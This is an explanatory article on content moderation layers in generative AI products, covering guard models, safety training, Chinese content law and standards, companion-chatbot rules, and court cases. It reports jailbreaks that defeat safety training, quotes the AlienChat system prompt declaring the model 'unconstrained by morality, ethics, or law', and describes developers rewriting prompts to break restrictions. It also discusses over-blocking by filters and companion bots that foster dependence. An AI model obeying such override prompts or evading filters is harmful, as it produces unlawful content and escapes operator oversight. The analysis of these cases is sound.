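# Legally required content moderation layers in consumer generative AI products, and how they relate to a model's safety training

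## What stands between a user and a model

Generative AI products such as chatbots and image generators run on models, which are programs that produce text or pictures. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. The public usually uses a model through a product, and most products include a moderation layer. This layer consists of the filters, classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories), rules and human review that an operator places around the model without changing its weights. The operator is the organisation that offers the product to the public, and may or may not be the model's developer. Some laws now require operators to have a moderation layer.

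Developers also put models through safety training, which changes the weights so that the model itself refuses some requests or changes its answers. In its July 2026 safety documentation for GPT-Live-1, a voice model, OpenAI distinguishes between training the model to respond safely and building system-level checks on inputs and generated outputs. Users can see the same apology in either case, but the two safeguards differ in who can change them and how fast. An operator can edit a list of blocked words on the day a regulator asks for it, while changing the model's own behaviour takes more training, which can unintentionally alter answers on other subjects.

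The operator checks both against a content standard, its written rules for what the product may produce in a given place. The standard is based partly on local law and partly on the operator's own policy.

### The path of a message

A hypothetical text chat service illustrates the steps. It handles 10 million messages a day, or about 116 a second on average, so a mistake that affects one message in a thousand affects 10,000 a day. Its operator offers it in China and in California. The operator downloaded the model instead of training it. The model is open-weight, which means its developer publishes the weights for others to run.

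Suppose a user in California asks the app which painkillers are dangerous to take together.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and age check | The product establishes who is asking, and from where | Operator | New settings or a new checking service |
| Input filter | A check reads the message before the model answers | Operator | An edited list, a new setting or a retrained filter |
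| System prompt | The model reads the operator's standing instructions | Operator | Edited text |
| Web search and files | The product adds outside text to what the model reads | Operator, with its search provider | New settings |
| Model | The model writes an answer | Developer, and also the operator if the weights are open | Retraining the model |
| Output filter | A check reads the answer during or after writing | Operator | As for the input filter |
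| Display | The user sees the answer, a refusal or a notice | Operator | New product code |
| Logging and human review | The operator stores exchanges and people read some of them | Operator | New storage rules or staff instructions |

The account check comes first because it determines which content standard applies. The app needs one standard for China and another for California, and perhaps a stricter one for minors in each place. OpenAI has safety standards for teenagers, and in August 2026 it first published dedicated tests of its models against them.

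Input filters can be very simple. In an October 2025 overview, OpenAI listed blocklists, hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files) and automated systems as guardrails, in a separate column from its training methods. A blocklist is quick to write but ignores context, so one that contained the word "overdose" would block any message using it, including one from a worried parent.

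The system prompt is even easier to change, but it only instructs the model and does not check its output. The operator can write there that the app must never state doses, but the model will follow that instruction only as reliably as its training allows. If the rule is legally binding, another layer has to catch the failures.

Web search brings in text that neither the user nor the operator wrote. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automated checks run on every request to its Claude Fable models and cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. A sentence in a web page the user never saw can therefore trigger a block.

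The same page describes what can happen after a flag, which is a filter's verdict that a message or answer probably breaks the standard. Anthropic may block a Fable request before the answer begins or partway through it. In most cases the Claude apps then send the request to a less capable model, show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the second model until the user switches back. Users can turn off this switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation. No second model answers requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Companies that build their own products on Fable through Anthropic's programming interface have to configure the fallback themselves; until they do, they receive only a signal that the model has stopped. These operators get the developer's filters but still have to decide what their own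 users will see. The operator of the example app gets no developer filters because it runs the weights on its own machines.

After displaying a reply, the service keeps a record of the exchange. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version, lists a default of 30 days' storage for safety monitoring. These records let human reviewers examine flags, hear complaints about wrong ones and correct the filter. They also contain private conversations, which in the example app would include the painkiller question.

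### How safety training works

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. At that stage it will continue a recipe for poison much as it would any other recipe. Safety training comes later and usually combines example answers with some form of reward.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the version of safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each category of sensitive request has a written specification that separates safe from unsafe output. The developers first give a model the request and the specification, tell it to consult the rules, and record its reasoning and answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining examples with the specification removed from the requests. This teaches it to follow the rules without seeing them, because training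 has encoded them in its weights.

In the second stage the model writes answers and receives a score for each. The score is a product,

r = h × s,

where s runs from 0 (a severe violation) to 1 (full compliance with the specification) and h runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. Take some invented values for a risky request. A complete and dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, which gives 0. A curt refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 earns 0.2. An answer that keeps to general information and suggests a safer course, with h = 0.7 and s = 1, earns 0.7, and training makes answers of that sort more likely. Preference training is a close relative: people or models compare pairs of answers, and training moves the model towards the preferred one.

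Earlier safety training taught models to either comply fully or refuse, and the choice depended on how a request sounded. Yuan and colleagues compare two prompts for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the one phrased like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. GPT-5 was trained to give three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial safe answer, and a refusal that offers an alternative. It withheld the specifics even for the engineering version, and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets.

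To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two matched models, one on refusals and one on partial safe answers, and ran them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The second model was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. These are OpenAI's tests of OpenAI's models, though matching the models makes the comparison fair. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a set of tests that hold the task fixed and vary the apparent intent, later found that models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across matched versions of a task, sometimes responding differently after a minor paraphrase. Safety training produces strong tendencies, but a law that forbids a kind of content outright requires something firmer, which is one reason to put a separate check behind the model.

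### Guard models, and the two ways they go wrong

The check between a user and a model is often a guard model, a separate model trained to judge whether a message or an answer breaks a content standard. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small guard model with 0.3 billion weights, compared with 7 to 27 billion in the guards it was tested against. It takes in a text and a list of labels, such as "safe", "unsafe" and 14 types of harm, and returns a probability for each label. An operator can retrain or replace a guard model without changing the model that replies to users.

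The filter outputs a probability, so the operator has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the filter flags content. Zaratiana and colleagues used 0.5 for the harm types. Any threshold leaves two kinds of error. A missed violation (a false negative) is forbidden content that the check lets through. Over-blocking (a false positive) is the refusal or removal of content that the standard allows.

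Suppose ten messages reach the example app and three of them break its standard. The guard model scores those three at 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40. Among the seven permitted messages, the painkiller question scores 0.60, another scores 0.45, and the rest score below 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter stops two violations, misses one and blocks the painkiller question. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three violations but wrongly blocks two messages. Raising it to 0.8 blocks no permitted messages but lets two violations through. No threshold gets all ten right because the scores of the two groups overlap, and only a better guard model can separate them.

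The overlap often comes from wording. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) gave several guard models a request about a fictional character's credit card, a few words at a time. The phrase "credit card details" influenced the verdict most, and moving it within the sentence could reverse that verdict. They also found such guards overconfident, so a score of 0.95 does not necessarily mean the guard is right 95% of the time.

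Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the model in the help page, illustrates the trade-off. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards were tuned conservatively and would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. After suspending access, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. In August, it cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The 85% figure covers all biology blocks, so it doesn't show how many of the eliminated blocks were false positives. The model kept its name through these changes, and the company's help page records the August change as an update to the classifier.

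### One model, two products

The November 2026 release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 clearly separates the model from the product. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Both have the same listed starting price.

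When a user's question to Fable triggers its cybersecurity safeguards, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answers instead. For the biology safeguards, the substitute is Opus 5. A vetted laboratory that puts the same question to Mythos may get an answer that draws on the newest model's full abilities. On one benchmark of scientific tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes gaps of this kind to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. A score therefore measures a model and its safeguards together, so a buyer or regulator needs to know which safeguards were on. Anthropic built these safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons under its own usage policy. A layer built to satisfy a content law has the same parts but must meet a different standard.

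Anyone who downloads open weights receives the model without the product built around it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its open-weight model of January 2025, measures what is lost. DeepSeek's own service compares each user message with a list of keywords. If a word matches, the service sends the message and the answer to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, with an eleven-point safety standard, and uses the verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange. One of the points is compliance with local policies, laws and regulations.

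DeepSeek tested the model with and without this layer on 1,120 questions about risky subjects, half in Chinese and half in English. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round safety training. Another model, GPT-4o, sorted the answers, and its labels matched human judgement in more than 95% of cases sampled from the first test. The last column here is the remainder.

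| Test | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, model alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Direct questions, with layer | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Jailbreaks, model alone | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Jailbreaks, with layer | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

By refusing to answer, the layer removed about two thirds of the unsafe answers to direct questions and nearly all of those that followed a jailbreak. It also removed some acceptable answers, as the share of safe, informative answers to direct questions fell by five percentage points. Every question in the set touched on a risk, so the refusal rates do not show how often the layer would refuse in ordinary traffic, where most messages are about everyday topics.

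*DeepSeek-R1* advises anyone who builds a service on the model to add a similar layer, and says they can write their own safety standards into the review step. The example app could use one text for China and another for California, both with the same weights. It is harder to establish what those weights already refuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the documentation of open-weight models and found little about most technical safeguards. None of the documents mentioned tamper-resistant training, which aims to keep safety behaviour in place after someone else modifies the weights. An operator that fine-tunes such a model for its own market, even just to give it a friendlier tone, cannot assume that the original refusals survive.

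## Establish what Chinese law requires

China specifies in unusual detail what a generative AI product must not show its users and which checks its operator must run. Government measures from 2023 set the basic duties. A national standard in force since November 2025 turns those duties into tests and procedures, and rules from July 2026 add duties for chatbots that play a friend, partner or relative. The operator of the example app has to work through the measures and the standard before launching it in China. The 2026 rules apply only if the app offers users a character to grow attached to.

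### The 2023 Interim Measures

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A "provider" is whoever offers the service, including through a programming interface. The example app's operator therefore has all of a provider's duties, even though another company trained its model. The Measures do not cover a university or firm that develops or uses a model without opening it to the public. If a service run from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the state internet department to have other bodies take "technical measures", a term broad enough to include blocking.

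Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. They must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, nor may they generate false and harmful information. The article also requires "effective measures" to prevent discrimination and improve accuracy, and respect for intellectual property, reputation and privacy.

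The difference in wording matters to anyone who builds a filter, because a provider can meet the accuracy duty by making a proper effort, but the ban on the listed political and obscene content has no stated tolerance. Courts seem to draw the same distinction. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes recent civil judgments as strict on illegal content and pragmatic on accuracy. Zou and Zhang, academics who have studied the Measures, also single out the safety of information content as a particular aim.

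Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content". A chatbot's operator is therefore responsible for what the chatbot writes, even when a user asked for it, whereas a social network can at least point to the user who wrote a post.

Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem and report to the authorities. The only example it gives of a correction is "model optimization training". Suppose a user reports that the example app has written a pamphlet calling for a province to secede. A new blocklist entry might stop the same pamphlet from appearing again, but the authorities can expect the operator to deal with the model as well. The example operator can retrain the model because it holds the weights, whereas a company that rents a model through an interface depends on the developer.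 If the user was deliberately using the service for something illegal, the operator must also warn the user, limit their functions or suspend their service, and keep the records.

Article 11 forbids providers to collect unnecessary personal information or to illegally retain messages that identify a user. An operator that stores all conversations in case a regulator asks for them may therefore violate Article 11.

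The Measures do not mention input or output filters. They require a provider to act once it discovers illegal content, but do not specify how hard it must look for that content. In the AlienChat case, described below, a Shanghai court later interpreted the Measures as requiring review of both inputs and outputs.

Article 17 adds a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define the phrase, but a general chatbot open to millions of people is an obvious candidate. In practice, the filing works more like a licence, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an analysis by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Providers submit documents showing how they comply, and the authorities test the model themselves before launch.

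Article 21 refers breaches first to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a breach, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Criminal law applies if the conduct is a crime.

### The list of 31 risks

The Measures don't explain how an operator can tell whether a model is good enough. For that, operators use *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025). The State Administration for Market Regulation issued it jointly with China's standards body in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, so some of the companies that have to comply also helped to write the tests.

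An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| Content against core socialist values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security or image; separatism; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and obscenity; false and harmful information; anything else that laws prohibit |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, and other kinds |
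| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, and other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, and other rights |
| Failure to meet the needs of particular services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, and content too unreliable to help the user |

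The last group applies to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance. If the example app presents itself as a source of medical information, a badly wrong answer to the painkiller question falls into this group. It might also count as endangering someone's health.

Four of the groups end with an open category. The last item in the political group covers all other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, so the operator's content standard has to change whenever one of those laws or regulations does. Political content and discrimination carry more weight than the other groups. The appendix on assessment methods has operators build their keyword libraries around these two groups, and it draws the questions that a model must refuse from them. Bit Wise concluded from the same pattern in the May 2024 draft that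 political censorship was the bottom line.

### A threshold for the model's raw output

The standard sets separate requirements for the model and the service around it. At the model level, at least 90% of sampled content must be free of all 31 risks. The State Administration for Market Regulation defines this content as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing, so an output filter cannot raise this percentage.

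On the direct questions in DeepSeek's own test, its R1 model would have cleared 90% only with its moderation layer, but only the model's result without that layer counts. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek wrote its own questions and used its own criteria. Still, it shows why an operator cannot download just any capable model, add filters and expect to pass.

A model that meets the 90% standard can still give illegal answers, which Article 4 of the Measures prohibits. The operator has to stop these answers with the moderation layer. Testers measure the 90% on questions written to bring out the listed risks, so the failure rate should be far lower among everyday requests, such as those for recipes or homework help.

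A model that refused everything would also break the standard. Models must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or unhealthy information, but "all other questions shall be answered". Over-blocking therefore counts against the provider, at least formally, and is tested with separate question banks. The standard also calls for technical measures to make answers more accurate and helpful.

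Several model-level duties begin long before launch. Providers must assess each source of training data by random sampling and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy. "Illegal or unhealthy" refers mainly to the 29 risks in the table's first four groups. Providers must also filter all training data, make safety one of the main measures of quality during training, and check the model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. An operator that downloads finished weights can do little about the data used to train them. It can fine-tune the model and test the result, and it needs a procedure for reassessing safety after any important update.

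### Input checks and output checks

The service-level duties are closer to a moderation layer in the ordinary sense. Operators must check what users type, using keywords, classification models and other means. They must also set and announce a rule for suspending users, or taking a similar measure, when they keep entering illegal or unhealthy information or reach a certain number of such entries in a day. The standard leaves the number to the operator. Under a low limit, a novelist or historian whose work keeps setting off the filter would be penalized, so the false-positive rate matters more here than when a single message is blocked.

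The operator must also have enough monitoring staff for the scale of the service. Their duties include following national policy and analysing complaints from outside, and the operator must use what they find to improve the content. The standard does not require staff to read every message, which would be impossible at the example app's 10 million messages a day, and it sets no ratio of staff to users.

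Input and output get different treatment, and the clause numbers are worth having when a lawyer or an auditor asks.

| What the operator checks | Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 5.3(a) | Monitor model input continuously for malicious attacks, such as text that smuggles in instructions |
| Input | 6.5(a) | Detect illegal or unhealthy user input, and announce and apply suspension rules |
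| Raw output | 5.2(a) | Reach 90% on sampled content; this is a test of the model, with no filter involved |
| Output on servers | 6.5(b) | Employ monitoring staff and improve the content promptly in light of what they find |
| Output on devices | 6.7(b) | Review generated content with keyword libraries or similar technology, and keep safety logs |

Clause 6.7 covers models that run on a user's own phone or computer. It requires the device to have a security module that reviews what the model generates, keeps logs, and updates its keyword library whenever the device connects to the network. No other clause in the main text plainly requires an output filter. For models that run on the operator's servers, as most chatbots do, the main text doesn't require software to check each answer before the user sees it. The reason may be that staff can monitor a server at any time but can't monitor an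 offline device.

A server-run product still needs an output filter. Bit Wise read the 2024 draft as requiring providers to monitor output as well as input, and Article 14 requires an operator that finds illegal answers to stop them, regardless of the standard's provisions on servers. Input checks also miss a good deal, because a harmless-looking question can get a forbidden answer, which only an output check will catch.

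### Whether the standard binds

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, not a mandatory one. Bit Wise states that the standard is not legally binding but may become binding in practice. This would happen through the filing under Article 17. The introduction to the finished standard says that it supports filing, testing and evaluation, and it is aimed mainly at the services with influence over public opinion that Article 17 covers.

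According to Bit Wise's account of the draft, an applicant submits its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions. Providers can run the standard's tests themselves or pay an outside agency, but industry insiders said that almost nobody chose an agency. Officials also run their own tests. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, often wanted higher scores than the standard requires.

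Enforcement looks weaker for requirements that regulators cannot test from outside. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing training data and protecting intellectual property were hard to enforce, and a Beijing technology worker argued that companies could conceal non-compliant data. Editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who worked on the standard's English translation, also say it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry. Regulators can check a chatbot's answer to a question in seconds, so enforcement probably focuses on the product's visible behaviour.

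Under a technical document from February 2024, a provider building on another company's foundation model should use one already filed with the authorities. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Llama 3, but some Chinese lawyers thought a provider could still get approval after enough fine-tuning. The May 2024 draft of the standard dropped the clause, which removed an explicit obstacle for the example operator. The operator must still file its service, and Article 7 of the Measures requires foundation models to have lawful sources.

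### Companion chatbots since July 2026

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other departments published separate measures for "human-like interaction services", which took effect on 15 July. They cover products that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants and education among the exclusions. The new measures do not cover the example app while it answers questions about painkillers. If it added a feature that let users design a boyfriend who remembers their day, the new measures would cover that feature, and the 2023 Measures would still apply. Unlike the 2023 Measures, the new ones do not mention foreign providers, and the law firm thinks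 they probably do not apply to those providers.

Article 8 repeats much of the usual list of prohibited content and adds bans on harms specific to companionship. A service must not encourage or glorify suicide or self-harm, or manipulate users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions. It must not excessively cater to users, induce dependence or damage their real relationships.

These duties are harder to meet with the filters described so far. A guard model can judge whether one message glorifies suicide, but a single message can't show that a user has become dependent on a character, because the evidence lies in weeks of conversation and in how long the user stays online. Latham & Watkins interprets the requirement for "content management technical measures" as making content moderation essential, with output filtering among the practical means. To address dependence, an operator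 would also need to measure use over time and decide how much is too much.

The measures also require the operator to act on what it detects. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the operator detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A false positive therefore means alarming that person unnecessarily, which is a more serious error than refusing to answer. The service must remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are talking to an AI, and tell them how long they have been using it after every two consecutive hours of use.

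Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, even with parental consent. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. Providers must take steps to identify minors and put them in a special mode with time limits and periodic reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Content that is lawful for adults is unlawful for minors if it might lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour, develop extreme emotions or pick up unhealthy habits.

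A provider must submit a safety assessment before it launches a companion service or adds companion features to an existing product. It must submit another when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the assessment and filing exist before they list the app. The fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) where a violation endangers life and health and causes harm. An order to close the service would cost most companies far more.

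*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan 段, Wang 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, connects these measures with new ethics reviews for AI and with draft rules for digital humans, which would matter to an operator whose companion has a face. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin 辛, 2026) compares the draft companion measures with laws in New York and California. In Xin's reading, the American laws let adults choose their relationships and intervene in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and aims to build social values into the product.

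### What happened to companion users

Large companies responded by removing companion features from their general chatbots. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen dropped theirs on the day the measures took effect, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), and Tencent had withdrawn its companion service from Yuanbao on 30 June. Qwen closed the feature at once, while Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, a sister app. These removals went further than the measures required, because the measures do not ban virtual partners for adults, and ByteDance kept a product where adults could have them.

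Users reported grief after the shutdown. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a 24-year-old student who had talked to a Doubao character for more than five hours a day and credited it with pulling her out of self-doubt. Another user, who had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a copy of an ex-boyfriend, described her use as an addiction that kept her attached to the past. After the shutdown, she paid for a replacement elsewhere. Her story supports the regulators' worry about dependence, but it also shows how easily a user can get around the shutdown. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some users suspected the government wanted to raise the birth rate, but their suspicion is weak evidence of the government's motive.

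Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should let people save memories, move their characters and mourn. Interviews like these cannot show whether dependence has fallen across the population or whether minors are safer. Other companion apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began to ask for identity documents, so part of the effect was to move people to smaller services with stricter age checks.

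### The AlienChat case

AlienChat was a companion app that offered young people intimacy and emotional support. Its developers started work in May 2023, connected the app to a foreign large language model, and released it the following month. They ranked popular characters and rewarded their creators. By the time the police stepped in, the app had more than 116,000 registered users, over 24,000 of them paying, and had taken in 3.63 million yuan in membership fees, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's (扬子晚报) *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

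In April 2024, after a user complained, police arrested two people who had developed and run the app, and the service stopped. Investigators then examined 12,495 chat segments from a random sample of 150 paying users. They classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one. Such content was therefore routine among paying users, but the sample does not cover the other 92,000 or so users, who paid nothing and may have used the app differently.

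In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both defendants of producing obscene materials for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) describes the court's reasoning. The developers had connected the app to the foreign model without a security assessment or registration. Their system prompts included "explicit sexual content is allowed" and told the model that it could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The court treated this wording as proof of intent. It also held that the defendants had played a decisive part in producing the content, and cited the Interim Measures for the principle that a provider is legally responsible as the content's producer.

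AlienChat had only partial moderation. Its developers reviewed the background descriptions of characters but did not substantively review what users typed or what the model answered. A criminal court found that this violated the Interim Measures. The finding matters to operators because neither the Measures nor the standard expressly requires an output filter on a server-run service.

The defence disputed the intent and the cause. Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for the developer with the longer sentence, said the prompt was meant to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. Zhou also argued that foreign models at the time were prone to giving sexual answers and that users had steered the conversations in that direction. The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* reports a further argument that it was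 hard to identify a victim because the chats were private exchanges between one person and a machine. Zhou thought a warning or an order to fix the product would have been appropriate for a start-up that had not built the underlying model.

The argument about cause is that the prompt explains less of the result if the model would have produced the same material without it. Zhou asked the appeal court to hear experts and to allow experiments on whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. The prompt weakens Zhou's case because, by Zhou's own account, it told the model to expect explicit sexual content, which is hard to reconcile with a wish for livelier conversation.

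Legal opinion was also divided. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that developers supply a tool and at most help users generate pornography, and questioned why developers should go to prison when nobody charges the users. An analyst who spoke anonymously to the South China Morning Post disagreed, arguing that a product designed to generate explicit content disrupts public order even in private chats.

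The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned over the technical questions. At the second hearing, on 21 May, an expert chosen by the court testified, mainly on technical points such as whether the model had obvious defects, as Zhou told the Southern Metropolis Daily (*大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑*, carried by NetEase (网易), 2026). In its final judgment on 3 December 2026, the court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit but left both prison terms unchanged.

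Liu (刘, 2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, traces how the charge against one developer changed at each stage of the case. Police detained the developer for producing obscene materials, prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating them, and the indictment named only dissemination. The trial court convicted the developer of production alone, and the appeal court settled on both. The trial court had accepted that private chats lacked the features of dissemination, so the appeal court seems to have rejected the defence's argument about privacy. Press accounts of the judgment relied on the defence lawyer and a defendant's family and did not include the court's reasons, so it is hard to know how broadly the change applies.

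### An operator who merely filters badly

AlienChat's developers wrote instructions that invited the forbidden content and profited from it. A second conviction, in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, was for similar conduct. Legal Daily's (法治日报) *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that a former AI programmer at a large games company and five others rewrote system prompts to break a model's restrictions and added a function for obscene images. Their service generated more than 370,000 still images and took in about US$24,000. The six received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

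The judge in that case, Zhu Zhanglin, explained that the developers counted as producers, although users chose the characters and typed the requests, because everything users did took place inside a framework the developers had built, and the developers had real control over the output. Zhu contrasted this with an ordinary model, whose built-in filters make it a general-purpose tool. This reasoning depends on active steps to defeat those filters, so it does not cover an operator who leaves them in place, adds a guard model and misses some violations.

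Regulators can still act against such an operator. In June 2025 the Shanghai internet regulator summoned the chat app Zhumengdao over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors, Sixth Tone reported. Two years earlier the developer MiniMax pulled its companion app Glow from several app stores because of pornographic content. Its product manager said 80% of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with their companions. Sixth Tone mentions no prosecution in either case.

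In civil cases, courts look for fault. A chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Liang reports that providers able to show robust controls, including filtering and removal, have so far succeeded in defending such claims. Courts have held AI platforms liable for contributing to copyright infringement where they profited from infringing content and lacked reasonable controls. In those cases, users had uploaded pictures of the character Ultraman to train models that made lookalikes. Liang advises providers to keep records of incidents, warnings and complaints that they can produce in court.

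Neither conviction settles whether an operator is criminally liable if it never wrote a prompt like AlienChat's, but learns from complaints that its filter lets through large amounts of obscene material and keeps charging for access. Neither judgment binds other Chinese courts. The trial court criticized AlienChat's missing reviews, which suggests that prosecutors would use the weak filter as evidence, but they would still have to prove intent without an incriminating prompt. The Beijing News found that, since the arrests, some developers have lengthened their lists of sensitive words and invited users to test their filters.

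## Establish what other countries require

Outside China, an operator's duties are spread across consumer statutes, platform rules, criminal law and product-safety law, and no single document sets out what to block and how to test it. Two laws about the same content can also impose completely different duties. One may require a hotline notice, while another bans the product. To decide whether it needs a moderation layer, an operator should look first at what each law requires it to do, and then at the content the law covers.

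### Four forms of duty

**A named measure** is a specific thing the operator must do. For example, California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, requires the service to refer a user to a crisis line when the user expresses suicidal thoughts. Safety training may get a model to do this in most cases. The law also requires a reminder to minors every three hours, which needs a timer in the product's code.

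**A process duty** requires the operator to assess risks, keep a protocol or publish reports. The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes one on very large online platforms. An operator can list safety training as a measure in its assessment, but safety training cannot replace the assessment. An operator might even meet a process duty without any filter, provided it can defend that choice to the regulator.

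Under a **result duty**, the operator must prevent certain content or behaviour from appearing, by whatever method it chooses. New York's October 2026 law on chatbots and children mostly imposes this kind of duty. Training alone would be enough only if the model never failed. DeepSeek's R1 often failed without its moderation layer, so the operator needs a second check.

**A capability ban** forbids offering a product that could produce certain output, even if it never has. Connecticut's rule on AI companions for minors is the clearest example. Training and filters can't guarantee that a capability is gone, because a jailbreak may get past both. The safest way to comply may be an age check that keeps minors out.

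Many laws mix these forms. For example, the EU's new ban on tools that undress people in pictures is a capability ban, but it exempts providers of general-purpose generators if their safeguards are good enough.

### Companion chatbots in twelve American states

The United States has no general federal law on what chatbots may say, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

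All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Operators usually may not offer the chatbot in the state without this protocol. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and several states require detection of eating disorders or violence against others.

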